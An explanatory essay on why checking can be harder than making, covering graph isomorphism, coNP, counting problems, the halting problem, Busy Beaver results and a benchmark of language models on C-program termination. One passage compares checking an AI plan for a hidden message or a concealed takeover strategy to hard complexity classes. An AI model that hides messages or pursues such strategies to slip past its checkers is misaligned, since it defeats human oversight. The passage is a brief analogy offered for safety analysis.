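Guessing of this kind relies on a quick way to check each guess. A maker can sometimes do without one by choosing cases where the answer is obvious, but a checker must handle any case it is given. Chandak and colleagues illustrate this with graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A maker can produce a non-isomorphic pair by drawing two graphs with different numbers of lines.

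Deciding whether an arbitrary pair of graphs is isomorphic is harder, because two graphs can have the same number of lines without being isomorphic. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but they are not isomorphic because only the hexagon is in one piece. Simple comparisons like this settle many pairs, but no known collection of them settles every pair in polynomial time. Trying every relabelling is impractical for large graphs. A graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years.

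Correct answers can be easy to recognise even when there are many of them. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and the last digit is enough to recognise one. The maker's advantage depends on whether some candidates are much harder to judge than the ones the maker would choose.

#### Is recognising non-isomorphic graphs NP-hard?

Chandak and colleagues say that graph isomorphism is NP-hard, and that verifying that an arbitrary pair of graphs is not isomorphic is NP-hard too. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved either claim. The survey *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (2020) describes the exact complexity of graph isomorphism as a major open question.

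There are good reasons to doubt that graph isomorphism is NP-hard. *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (Babai, 2015) gives an algorithm whose running time on graphs with *n* points is at most exp((log *n*)^*c*) for some constant *c*, once *n* is large enough. This bound, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the previous best bound, from 1983, of about exp(√(*n* log *n*)). For example, when *n* is a million, a quasi-polynomial bound of *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10¹²⁰, while the 1983 bound is about 10¹⁶¹⁴. *Graph isomorphisms in quasi-polynomial time* (Helfgott, Bajpai and Dona, 2017) gives a separate exposition of Babai's method.

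If graph isomorphism were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The same would follow if recognising non-isomorphic pairs were NP-hard, since one algorithm answers both questions. Most researchers have considered quasi-polynomial algorithms for all of NP very unlikely, partly because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm claimed in October 2026 would refute that conjecture and remove one reason for doubt, but it would not show that 3-SAT can be solved in quasi-polynomial time unless it ran that fast.

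Babai also cites two older pieces of evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete, that is, not both NP-hard and in NP. An efficient method for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic would also make it possible to count the relabellings that match them, and nobody has observed this equivalence between deciding and counting in any NP-complete problem. A 1987 result from the theory of interactive proofs shows that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP would collapse to its second level, which researchers also consider unlikely.

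In practice, graph isomorphism is much easier than factoring. Babai describes it as solved for all practical purposes, since programs such as nauty and Traces handle it very efficiently. He also says that nobody knows how to construct hard instances of it, while apparently hard instances of factoring are plentiful. Pairs of non-isomorphic graphs are therefore a weaker example than semiprimes of something that is easy to make and hard to recognise.

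A better example for Chandak and colleagues' purpose is an unsatisfiable logical formula, meaning one that is false whichever of its variables are true. Anyone can make one by writing "*A* and not *A*". Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is unsatisfiable is NP-hard in the sense above, because a fast method would also identify the satisfiable formulas, and satisfiability is NP-complete.

### Answers with no known short witness

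An unsatisfiable formula is also an example of a claim that may be hard to support with evidence. Consider a device with three switches, *A*, *B* and *C*, that fails whenever this formula is true:

(*A* or *B*) and (not *B* or *C*)

The same formula raises four questions. In the last, one player sets switch *A*, a second player sets *B*, and the first player then sets *C*. The first player wins if the formula is true at the end.

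| Question | Answer here | Type of problem | Short witness known for every instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some setting make the formula true? | Yes | NP | For "yes" |
| Does no setting make it true? | No | coNP | For "no" |
| How many settings make it true? | 4 | Counting (#SAT) | No |
| Can the first player force a win? | Yes | PSPACE | No |

With three switches there are only eight settings, so anyone can answer all four questions by trying every setting. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years.

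#### "There is no flaw"

The class coNP contains the yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked witnesses. A single setting that makes the device fail, such as all three switches on, shows that it has a flaw. To show that it has no flaw, we have to rule out failure in every setting, and no known form of proof does this briefly for all formulas.

Some such claims have short proofs. We can see without any search that "*A* and not *A*" is never true. Similarly, a number's complete factorisation is a witness to whether or not it is a semiprime. The factors 7 and 13 prove that 91 is a semiprime, and the factors 3, 5 and 7 prove that 105 is not. Recognising semiprimes is therefore in both NP and coNP.

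No one knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that can be checked quickly. This is equivalent to asking whether NP equals coNP. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow studied the question in 1979 by asking how short proofs can be. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) explains that they defined a proof system for a set as a polynomial-time function whose outputs are exactly the members of that set. The function takes a proof as input and outputs the statement it proves. NP equals coNP if and only if some proof system for unsatisfiable formulas has a polynomial-length proof for every such formula. Most researchers doubt that such a system exists, but it would if P equals NP, because a checker could then quickly determine that a formula is unsatisfiable without needing a proof.

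The same distinction came up in the discussion of Wentworth's post. One commenter said that it is usually easy to confirm a security problem in code once someone has pointed it out. Another replied that it is much harder to verify that code has no problems, and that confirming and fixing a series of them does not show that none remain.

#### Counting solutions

The problem of counting the settings that satisfy a formula is called #SAT, pronounced "sharp SAT". With three switches, an answer of 4 is easy to check. But suppose there are 100 switches and someone says that exactly a million settings make the device fail. A list of a million such settings would show that there are at least that many, but not that there are no others. The true count could also be around 10²⁹, and then even the list would be too long. The number alone doesn't help the checker with either difficulty, but a checker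 who can question the person making the claim may do better, as a later section explains.

#SAT is the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. It is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable or deciding whether it is unsatisfiable, because the formula is satisfiable if the count is more than 0 and unsatisfiable if it is 0.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a table shows which workers can do which jobs, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a way to give every worker a different job, if there is one. The number of such assignments is called the permanent of the table. For two workers and two jobs, with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In 1979 Leslie Valiant showed that computing the permanent for larger tables is as hard as #SAT, and conjectured that no formula-like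 procedure built from additions and multiplications can compute it in a polynomial number of steps.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of that conjecture and credited the proof to an internal version of its AI model Claude. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof had passed an automated check in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics, but no human mathematician had checked it. Even if the proof is correct, P versus NP remains open.

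#### Winning strategies

PSPACE contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in the switch game. The first player can, by turning *A* on and later turning *C* on, whatever the second player does with *B*. A computer can find this out by playing through every possible game, reusing the same memory each time.

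With 100 switches, each player makes 50 choices. One winning game does not prove that the first player has a winning strategy, because the opponent might have played badly. A complete strategy has to cover all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sequences of replies. Nobody knows a shorter form of evidence that works for every formula.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that checking real plans can raise similar problems. Checking that a plan contains no dangerous hidden message resembles a coNP problem, and checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world resembles a PSPACE problem. These are only analogies, because a question belongs to a complexity class only once it is defined precisely enough for an algorithm to answer.

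PSPACE includes NP and coNP, as well as questions about whether a #SAT count exceeds a given number. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, so it is only a conjecture that some of its problems have no fast method. A problem without short witnesses is still no harder to check than to solve, because a checker with enough time can run the solver.

Particular games can be far easier than the class as a whole. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The first player can win by taking one stick and then leaving a multiple of four after each turn. If the opponent takes *k* sticks, the first player takes 4 − *k*, so the pile shrinks by four each round until the first player takes the last stick. This rule covers every possible reply and takes a few seconds to check.

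## What does the halting problem prove?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. No algorithm solves it, whereas every yes/no problem in the previous section has an algorithm that does, even if it might take trillions of years.

It can be hard to tell whether even a short program halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is equivalent to the claim that it runs for ever. But one hard example does not prove that no general algorithm can decide whether programs halt.

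Textbooks usually credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects and questions such statements. In the 1936 paper, Turing asked whether a given machine that prints digits would go on printing them forever, and the name "halting problem" came later.

### The contrary program

Programs are text, so one program can read another, and a program can even read itself. A word counter, for example, can count the words in its own source code. The usual proof relies on this:

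1. Suppose someone has written a decider, D. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use D to write a new program, C. When C receives the text of a program P, it runs D to find out whether P halts on its own text.
3. If D's output is "halts", C goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs for ever", C stops.
4. Give C its own text. C runs D to find out whether C halts on its own text, and then does the opposite.

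If D outputs "halts", C runs for ever. If D outputs "runs for ever", C halts. D is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what step 1 supposes.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of a table like the one below, which has made-up entries. Each row shows what one program does when run on the text of each of several programs.

| | Text of P₁ | Text of P₂ | Text of P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
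| P₁ | **halts** | runs for ever | halts |
| P₂ | halts | **halts** | runs for ever |
| P₃ | runs for ever | halts | **runs for ever** |

C does the opposite of each diagonal entry, so it runs forever on the first two texts and halts on the third. It therefore differs from P₁ on the first text, P₂ on the second and P₃ on the third. A complete table has a row for every program, and C would differ from every row in the same way, so C can't be a program, and neither can D.

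### For every decider, a program

Suppose D runs the given program for a million steps and outputs "runs for ever" if the program hasn't stopped by then. When the matching C receives its own text, it spends more than a million steps running D. D outputs "runs for ever" and C then stops, so D is wrong about a program that halts after a few million steps.

We can repair D by adding a line that gives the right answer for C on its own text. But the repaired decider is a different program, so the recipe builds a different contrary program from it, and the repaired decider fails on that one. In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) repeats this repair without end and finds that every tester has infinitely many hard instances, though no instance is hard for all testers.

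Every proposed decider fails on some program, but no single program defeats them all, because a decider can always be repaired to give the right answer for any one program.

A tester that may also answer "I don't know" avoids the contradiction. Suppose T is such a tester, and is always right when it answers "halts" or "runs for ever". We write C as before, but make it stop when T's answer is "I don't know". T can't give either definite answer about C on its own text, because C would then do the opposite. T must therefore answer "I don't know", and C stops. Anyone who trusts T can conclude from this that C halts, even though T cannot give that answer.

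### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to nearly every question about what a program computes. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Take the property of squaring numbers, which a program has if it outputs *n*² for every whole number *n*. To find out whether a program P halts on an input *x*, write a new program Q that does the following with any number *n*:

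1. Run P on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Output *n*².

If P halts on *x*, Q reaches the second step and squares every number. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything. We could therefore use a decider for squaring to determine whether P halts on *x*, which no decider can do in general.

To adapt the argument to another property, we replace the second step with a program that has that property. This works if a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead, since a decider for one also decides the other.

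Valmari's example is whether a program correctly checks the syntax of the programming language C++. No algorithm can answer that for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), which applies the theorem to AI safety, notes that it does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length. Nor does the theorem cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a particular input, since a tester can run it for that many steps and see.

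### Evidence for halting and for running for ever

The finished run of a program is a witness that it halts. The number of steps in that run is enough to serve as the witness, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped.

An algorithm can also list all the halting programs. It runs the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, adding each program to the list when it stops. Every halting program eventually appears on the list, but a program that has not appeared yet may run for ever or may just be slow. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) describes the halting set as computably enumerable but undecidable.

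The halting problem resembles NP, where "yes" answers have witnesses and "no" answers might not. But an NP witness has to be short, while no algorithm can compute an upper limit on how long a halting program runs. If one could, we could run any program up to its limit and, if it was still running, conclude that it never halts.

Some programs that never halt also have simple witnesses. Suppose a program starts with *x* = 1 and keeps adding 2 until *x* equals 10. It never stops, because *x* is always odd. This fact serves as a witness because it is true at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out stopping, so we don't have to watch an infinite run.

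But no single set of mathematical rules supplies such a proof for every program that never halts. Take any consistent formal system whose proofs a computer can check, and which is strong enough to prove the outcome of any finished computation. If it had a proof for every program that runs for ever, we could decide halting:

1. Run the given program. At the same time, go through all possible proofs in order of length.
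2. If the program stops, answer "halts".
3. If a proof appears that the program never stops, answer "runs for ever".

Either the program would halt or the system would prove that it runs for ever. The proof in step 3 could not be wrong, because if the program did halt, the system could also prove that it halts and would be inconsistent. Since no algorithm can decide halting for every program, there must be some programs that run for ever but that the system cannot prove do so.

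Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, describe such cases as computations whose termination is neither provable nor refutable. They all run for ever, since a finished run would prove termination. By contrast, every unsatisfiable formula has a proof that it is unsatisfiable, even if the only one is a vast table of every setting of its variables.

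### The longest finished run

Very small programs can already run for a long time before halting. A Turing machine is a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of cells, one cell at a time. It has a fixed number of states, with one rule for each combination of state and symbol. Here is a machine with two states, A and B:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
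|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

If this machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s, it halts after six steps, leaving four 1s. No other two-state machine that halts takes longer. The Busy Beaver value S(*n*), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before halting on a tape full of 0s. No algorithm can compute S(*n*) for every *n*, because such an algorithm would give the upper limit that we have just ruled out.

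Individual values of S can still be proved. S(1) is 1, S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after exactly that many steps. The hard part was to prove that any five-state machine that runs longer never stops. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

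There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. The team filled in each rule only when a machine's run reached it, so machines differing only in unused rules counted as one. They also skipped machines that were identical except for the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines to classify.

Many of the machines that never halt soon start repeating themselves, which an algorithm can detect. For nearly all the others, the team used algorithms that search for a set of configurations, each consisting of a state, a head position and the contents of the tape. The set must include the starting configuration and exclude any that halts, and no step may lead out of it. The argument that *x* is always odd works the same way. None of the algorithms worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after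 more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

The team did the whole classification in Coq (now called Rocq), a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Rechecking it takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The proof also became available in Lean in July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter on this research. Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate all of it except the proofs for two machines, which followed later that month.

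#### Six states and beyond

The sixth value, S(6), is unknown, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound too large to write in ordinary notation. S(6) is larger than the last of three towers of 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has eight 10s, the second has as many 10s as the number the first represents, and the third has as many as the number the second represents.

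The number of undecided six-state machines fell from 1,214 in February 2026 to 608 on 30 October, counting machines with linked answers only once. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September attributes much of that month's progress to AI systems.

Whether Antihydra, one of the remaining machines, ever halts depends on a simple sequence of numbers. The sequence starts at 8. If a number n is even, the next number is 3n/2, and if n is odd, the next is (3n − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Antihydra halts if the sequence ever has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the chance of this below 1 in 10 to the power 224 million. But the estimate treats the sequence as random, and nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts. The Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule, is notoriously difficult,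 and the team predicts that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

Larger machines can encode better-known problems. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so determining S(25) would require settling the conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for most of mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove this. In September 2026 a Twitter user claimed to have found a similar machine with only 256 states, starting from a larger one found with GPT-6 Astra. The formal check of that claim was still in progress.

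### Can an algorithm settle almost all programs?

Every tester fails on infinitely many instances, but those could still be a tiny share of the total. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) give a proof, first published in 2006, that they are a tiny share for one common kind of Turing machine. A fast algorithm can decide whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

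In this model, the tape has a left-hand end, where the machine starts. If the machine moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without reaching the halt state, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting.

In a random program with an enormous number of states, almost every early step leads to a state the program has not visited before, whose rule is equally likely to move it left or right. The program therefore moves as if by coin tosses. Half of all such programs fall off on the first step, and about 99 per cent fall off within 6,400 steps. A theorem by George Pólya implies that a coin-tossing walk like this eventually falls off with probability 1.

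The algorithm runs a program until the program halts, moves off the end of its tape or returns to an earlier state. In the first two cases the algorithm reports whether the program halts, and in the third it stops without an answer. The third case becomes rarer as the number of states in the program grows.

The proof fails for machines with a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head has no edge to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether their result holds for these machines, and Bienvenu and colleagues also describe the question as open. A much weaker result is easy to prove. About 13.5 per cent of large programs have no rule that leads to the halt state, so they can't halt.

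Results about ordinary programming languages are just as sensitive to the details. Valmari invents SpaciousC++, which is C++ with one extra rule: a program halts immediately unless at least the first half of its text is spaces. Programmers could still write any C++ program in it by adding enough spaces. But a random program almost never starts with that many, so a tester can be right about nearly all programs just by counting spaces.

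Other languages give the opposite result. Building on work by Nancy Lynch, Valmari considers languages in which a program can end with a block of arbitrary data that it can read. In each such language, every tester fails on at least a fixed share of the programs up to a given length, once that length is large enough, and this share is the same for all testers. The share of all possible programs that a tester can settle is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on the programs people write.

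### Proving that a loop ends

Programmers usually want to know whether a program halts for every input. A finished run can't establish that, because it covers only one input. Consider this loop, where *x* and *y* can start as any two whole numbers, positive or negative:

```
while x < y:
    x = x + 2
    y = y + 1
```

The gap *y* − *x* shrinks by 1 on every pass, and the loop continues only while the gap is positive. If *x* starts at 3 and *y* at 10, the loop ends after seven passes. The gap is a ranking function, meaning a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot fall below some fixed limit while the loop continues. It is a witness that the loop ends for any starting values. We can check it with one line of algebra: (*y* + 1) − (*x* + 2) = (*y* − *x*) − 1.

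Euclid's algorithm also has a ranking function: the remainder, which gets smaller at each division and cannot become negative. For 91 and 35, the example in an earlier section, the remainders are 21, 14, 7 and 0.

A termination prover is a program that searches for such evidence automatically. It might start with the formula *ax* + *by* + *c* and use a constraint solver to look for values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make it a ranking function. Some loops need more than one quantity. Suppose *x* and *y* are positive, and each pass either lowers *y* by 1 or lowers *x* by 1 and resets *y* to any positive number. The starting values don't limit the number of passes, because each reset can make *y* arbitrarily large. But *x* can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls *y* drops by 1 on each pass, so the loop must end.

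A small change makes the first loop run for ever. If the last line adds 2 to *y* instead of 1, the gap never changes, so the loop never ends when *x* starts below *y*. The condition *x* < *y* is then a witness for non-termination, since it keeps the loop going and is still true after every pass. (These arguments assume numbers of unlimited size. Numbers in the C language usually have a fixed size, so a prover must also consider what happens when they get too large.)

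Real programs combine many loops, branches and changes to memory. UAutomizer, a leading tool, represents a program's possible paths as a diagram of states and transitions, and uses a logic solver to eliminate paths that the program cannot take. PROTON looks for a loop that returns to an earlier state, which would prove that the program can run for ever. If it finds none, it uses checks that give high confidence that the program terminates. Like any halting tester, these tools sometimes fail to give an answer.

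### Language models on termination tasks

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verification tools. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input. The models could answer that a program always halts, that it runs for ever on some input, or that the answer is unknown.

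A model that predicted non-termination also had to supply a witness, in the form of a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow for ever. UAutomizer then checked the graph. The researchers used the competition's scoring rules:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---:|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
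| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

These rules discourage guessing. A model gains on average by answering "terminates" only if it is right more than 16 times out of 17 (about 94 per cent). The same threshold applies to "does not terminate", even if the witness is valid whenever the verdict is correct.

The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model. One score used a single answer chosen at random. For the other, they drew ten answers and accepted a verdict only if all the answers other than "unknown" agreed; otherwise they recorded "unknown". The highest possible score was 4,079.

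| System | Single answer | Ten answers, unanimous |
|---|---:|---:|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| AProVE (third-placed tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every tool except PROTON when they gave ten answers, but lower than UAutomizer when they gave one. The comparison is rough, because the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per task, while the models ran on different hardware and were not official entries. The models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were most common among programs that run several threads at once.

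The models were much better at reaching verdicts than at supporting them. When they correctly predicted non-termination, UAutomizer accepted 41.4 per cent of GPT-5's witnesses and 40.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the rejected witness graphs were in the right format but did not describe a valid endless run. These percentages may be slightly low, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators approves it, and the study used only one.

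A model earned two points for a correct "terminates" verdict without giving a ranking function or any other evidence. GPT-5 gave a correct verdict with a valid witness on only about one in seven of all 2,328 tasks. The scores therefore mainly measure how well the models recognise terminating programs when someone else already knows the answer.

The required format explains part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also asked models for a condition describing exactly which inputs make a program run for ever, such as *x* < *y* for the altered loop above. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition 87 per cent of the time and a valid graph 80 per cent of the time. On another 40 programs, with conditions involving products and squares, it gave a correct condition 77 per cent of the time.

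Newer models have produced non-halting proofs that pass independent checks, though for Turing machines rather than C programs. In October 2026, 59 machines with two states and five symbols were officially undecided. BusyBeaverWiki reports that GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, had by then produced Lean proofs for 22 of them, and that a separate check in Rocq had confirmed those results by 3 November. The wiki also credits Claude Opus 4.6 with proving in March that 140 programs in Fractran, a minimal programming language, never halt. These are records of successes, so they don't show how often the models failed.

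## Why does the halting problem mislead as an example of hard checking?

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), used the halting problem as his counterexample in the 2022 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He compared writing a program that halts with verifying that a given program halts, and left readers to debate what this means for alignment.

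One commenter objected that the making and checking tasks don't match. They argued that the hard part is writing a single algorithm that works for any program, not verifying that a program halts. For a fair comparison, the maker would have to generate all the programs that halt, which the commenter said is also impossible. They suggested semiprimes as a better example, arguing that verifying one would mean factoring it. Semiprimes are the better example, but parts of this argument need correcting.

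### One program against every program

In Wentworth's comparison, the maker can write any halting program, however simple, but the recogniser has to be right about every program, including ones nobody would write if asked for a program that halts. The table lists these two demands separately.

| Task | Halting programs | Semiprimes |
|---|---|---|
| Make one | Easy: write a program that prints a word and stops | Easy: multiply two primes |
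| List all | An algorithm can list them, but not in order of length | An algorithm can list them in order of size |
| Recognise one particular instance | Some one-line program gives the right answer, but we may not know which | The same |
| Recognise any instance | No algorithm can do it | Algorithms can do it, but nobody knows a fast one |

Wentworth compares the first row with the last. The semiprime example has the same mismatch, because its maker could just write down 6 while its recogniser must handle every number. So the mismatch can't be what makes semiprimes the better example.

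Another commenter thought the discussion had confused two claims. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one. The second is that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy once someone points it out. The commenter thought both were probably true, and they don't conflict. The halting problem illustrates the first claim but has little bearing on the second.

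### Can anyone list all the halting programs?

The procedure in the previous section, which runs more and more programs for longer and longer, eventually lists every program that halts and never lists one that doesn't. In that sense, it can generate all the halting programs, although it never finishes, just as a procedure that lists all the semiprimes never finishes.

The order of the list matters, though. An algorithm can list the semiprimes in increasing order, so when 106 comes straight after 95, we know that none of the numbers from 96 to 105 is a semiprime. Halting programs appear in an order that depends on how long they run, so a very short program may appear after millions of longer ones. No algorithm can list them in order of length. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts by waiting until the list reached longer programs and checking whether ours had appeared.

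No algorithm can tell, for every length, when the list of halting programs up to that length is complete. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that the list is complete for a particular size, as they did for Turing machines with five states.

We could work out which programs up to a given length halt if we knew how many of them do. Suppose programs are strings of 0s and 1s that take no input. There are 2,097,150 strings of 1 to 20 digits, and we can count any that aren't valid programs as not halting. If we knew exactly how many of these strings halt, we could run them all in parallel until that many had stopped, and we would know that the rest never halt. A number of at most seven decimal digits would therefore settle more than two million halting questions. If the number were too low, we would wrongly conclude that some halting programs never halt, and if it were too high, we would wait for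 ever. No algorithm can compute the correct number for every length.

The commenter was therefore right that the difference between making and checking disappears when both must cover every program. Given a complete list of the halting programs up to some length, we can check whether any program up to that length halts, and an algorithm that can check this for each program can also produce the list. No algorithm can do either task for every length.

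### Is a single program easy to check?

The commenter also said that verifying whether a program halts isn't what is difficult. Taken literally, this is true of any single program, as another commenter on Wentworth's post explained. Suppose one program only prints "Yes" and another only prints "No". For any program we choose, one of these two correctly answers whether it halts.

A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances. For a single machine, such as Antihydra, the six-state machine from the previous section, a correct decider always exists. If Antihydra halts, the program that prints "Yes" is correct, and otherwise the program that prints "No" is. Both run instantly, without analyzing the machine. Likewise, any finite collection of programs has a correct decider, because some table contains all the right answers.

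But this doesn't make Antihydra easy to check, since nobody knows which of the two programs to use. It also doesn't distinguish halting from semiprimes, because a hard-coded answer exists for any single number too. MathWorld lists RSA-1024, a 309-digit number from the RSA challenge, without a factorisation. A program that just prints "Yes" correctly answers whether it is a semiprime. Some program of under 400 characters prints both of its prime factors, and anyone could type it in a few minutes if they knew the digits.

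When people call a single instance hard, they usually mean that nobody knows a practical way to find the answer. Antihydra and RSA-1024 are both hard in this sense, but this does not follow from undecidability or worst-case hardness.

### Hard cases that are easy to make

A third commenter proposed a stricter test, arguing that the halting example is relevant only if some particular program halts and is easier to write than to verify.

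Antihydra fails this test because it almost certainly runs for ever, and nobody can offer it as an example of a halting program without first proving that it halts. The program that prints a word and stops also fails, because anyone can verify that it halts by reading or running it. Another commenter noted that a checker can accept any program that has no loops or recursive calls (where a piece of code runs itself again), which covers the most obvious programs a maker might write.

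Semiprimes pass the equivalent test easily, because the recipe for a 2,048-bit semiprime produces a new hard number each time someone runs it. These numbers are hard even for people who know the recipe, because multiplying the primes hides the evidence the maker had.

Undecidability provides no such recipe. It means that every decider fails on some programs, but those could be programs that nobody would write, or programs that another decider handles easily. Even the share of programs on which deciders fail depends on the programming language, as the previous section explained.

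Other commenters suggested examples using a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from it. In one example, the maker picks a large prime, computes its hash and hands over only the hash. The recogniser must decide whether a given string is the hash of a prime.

The commenter noticed that this needs a limit on the size of the prime. A typical hash has 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings. Without a limit, there are infinitely many primes, so nearly every string is probably the hash of one and the recogniser can always answer yes. If we allow only 40-digit primes, there are about 10³⁸ of them, and the chance that a random string is the hash of one is about 1 in 10³⁹. A recogniser that tried every prime at a billion a second would need about 3 × 10²¹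 years.

The other example is a maze of numbers. The maker picks some random numbers, computes their hash, places the numbers along a path through a grid and fills the remaining cells with more random numbers. The question is whether the numbers along any path through the grid have that hash. As with semiprimes, both examples work because the maker's random choices are easy to make and hard to reconstruct.

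We can also use a semiprime to write a halting program that is hard to recognise. Let *N* be the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, and write this program:

```
count the prime factors of N by trial division
if there are exactly two, stop
otherwise, loop for ever
```

The maker knows that this program halts, although no computer will ever finish running it. To find out whether it halts, someone who doesn't know the factors would have to determine whether *N* is a semiprime. The program passes the third commenter's test, but not because of undecidability. For every value of *N*, an algorithm can decide whether the program halts, and the only obstacle is how long the known algorithms take.

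Proving that a number is a semiprime doesn't always require knowing its factors, so the comment that proposed semiprimes needs a qualification. According to MathWorld, Don Reble used a theorem about elliptic curves in 2005 to generate a 1,084-digit number that was provably a semiprime but whose factors were unknown. In 2021 Vitto found a weakness in the construction, factored the number and introduced a new way to make semiprimes with certificates. Both methods produce special numbers that come with a proof, so they don't help anyone recognise an ordinary product of two random primes.

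The halting problem is still the safer example in one respect, because its undecidability is a theorem, whereas the difficulty of recognising semiprimes is only a conjecture.

### A halting program that the checker misses

Part of Wentworth's claim survives these objections. Suppose K is a sound checker for halting that always finishes. Anyone who has K's code can write a program S that halts and that K will not accept:

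```
run K on the text of this program
if K accepts, loop for ever
otherwise, stop
```

S is a version of the contrary program from the previous section. K can't accept S without being wrong, so K rejects S, and S stops.

For example, let K be the checker that accepts a program only if it has no loops or recursive calls. S has a loop in its second line, so K rejects it, and S stops without reaching the loop.

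A commenter on Wentworth's post had guessed that for every easy way to verify, there is an easy way to generate instances it can't verify, though they allowed that there might be subtleties. S confirms the guess for halting. K fails on S, which is easy to write, since S is only a few lines longer than K and takes only slightly longer to run.

However, S is hard only for K, since anyone who knows that K is sound can tell that S halts. But a product of two large random primes is hard to factor with any published method.

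### Sending unclear programs back

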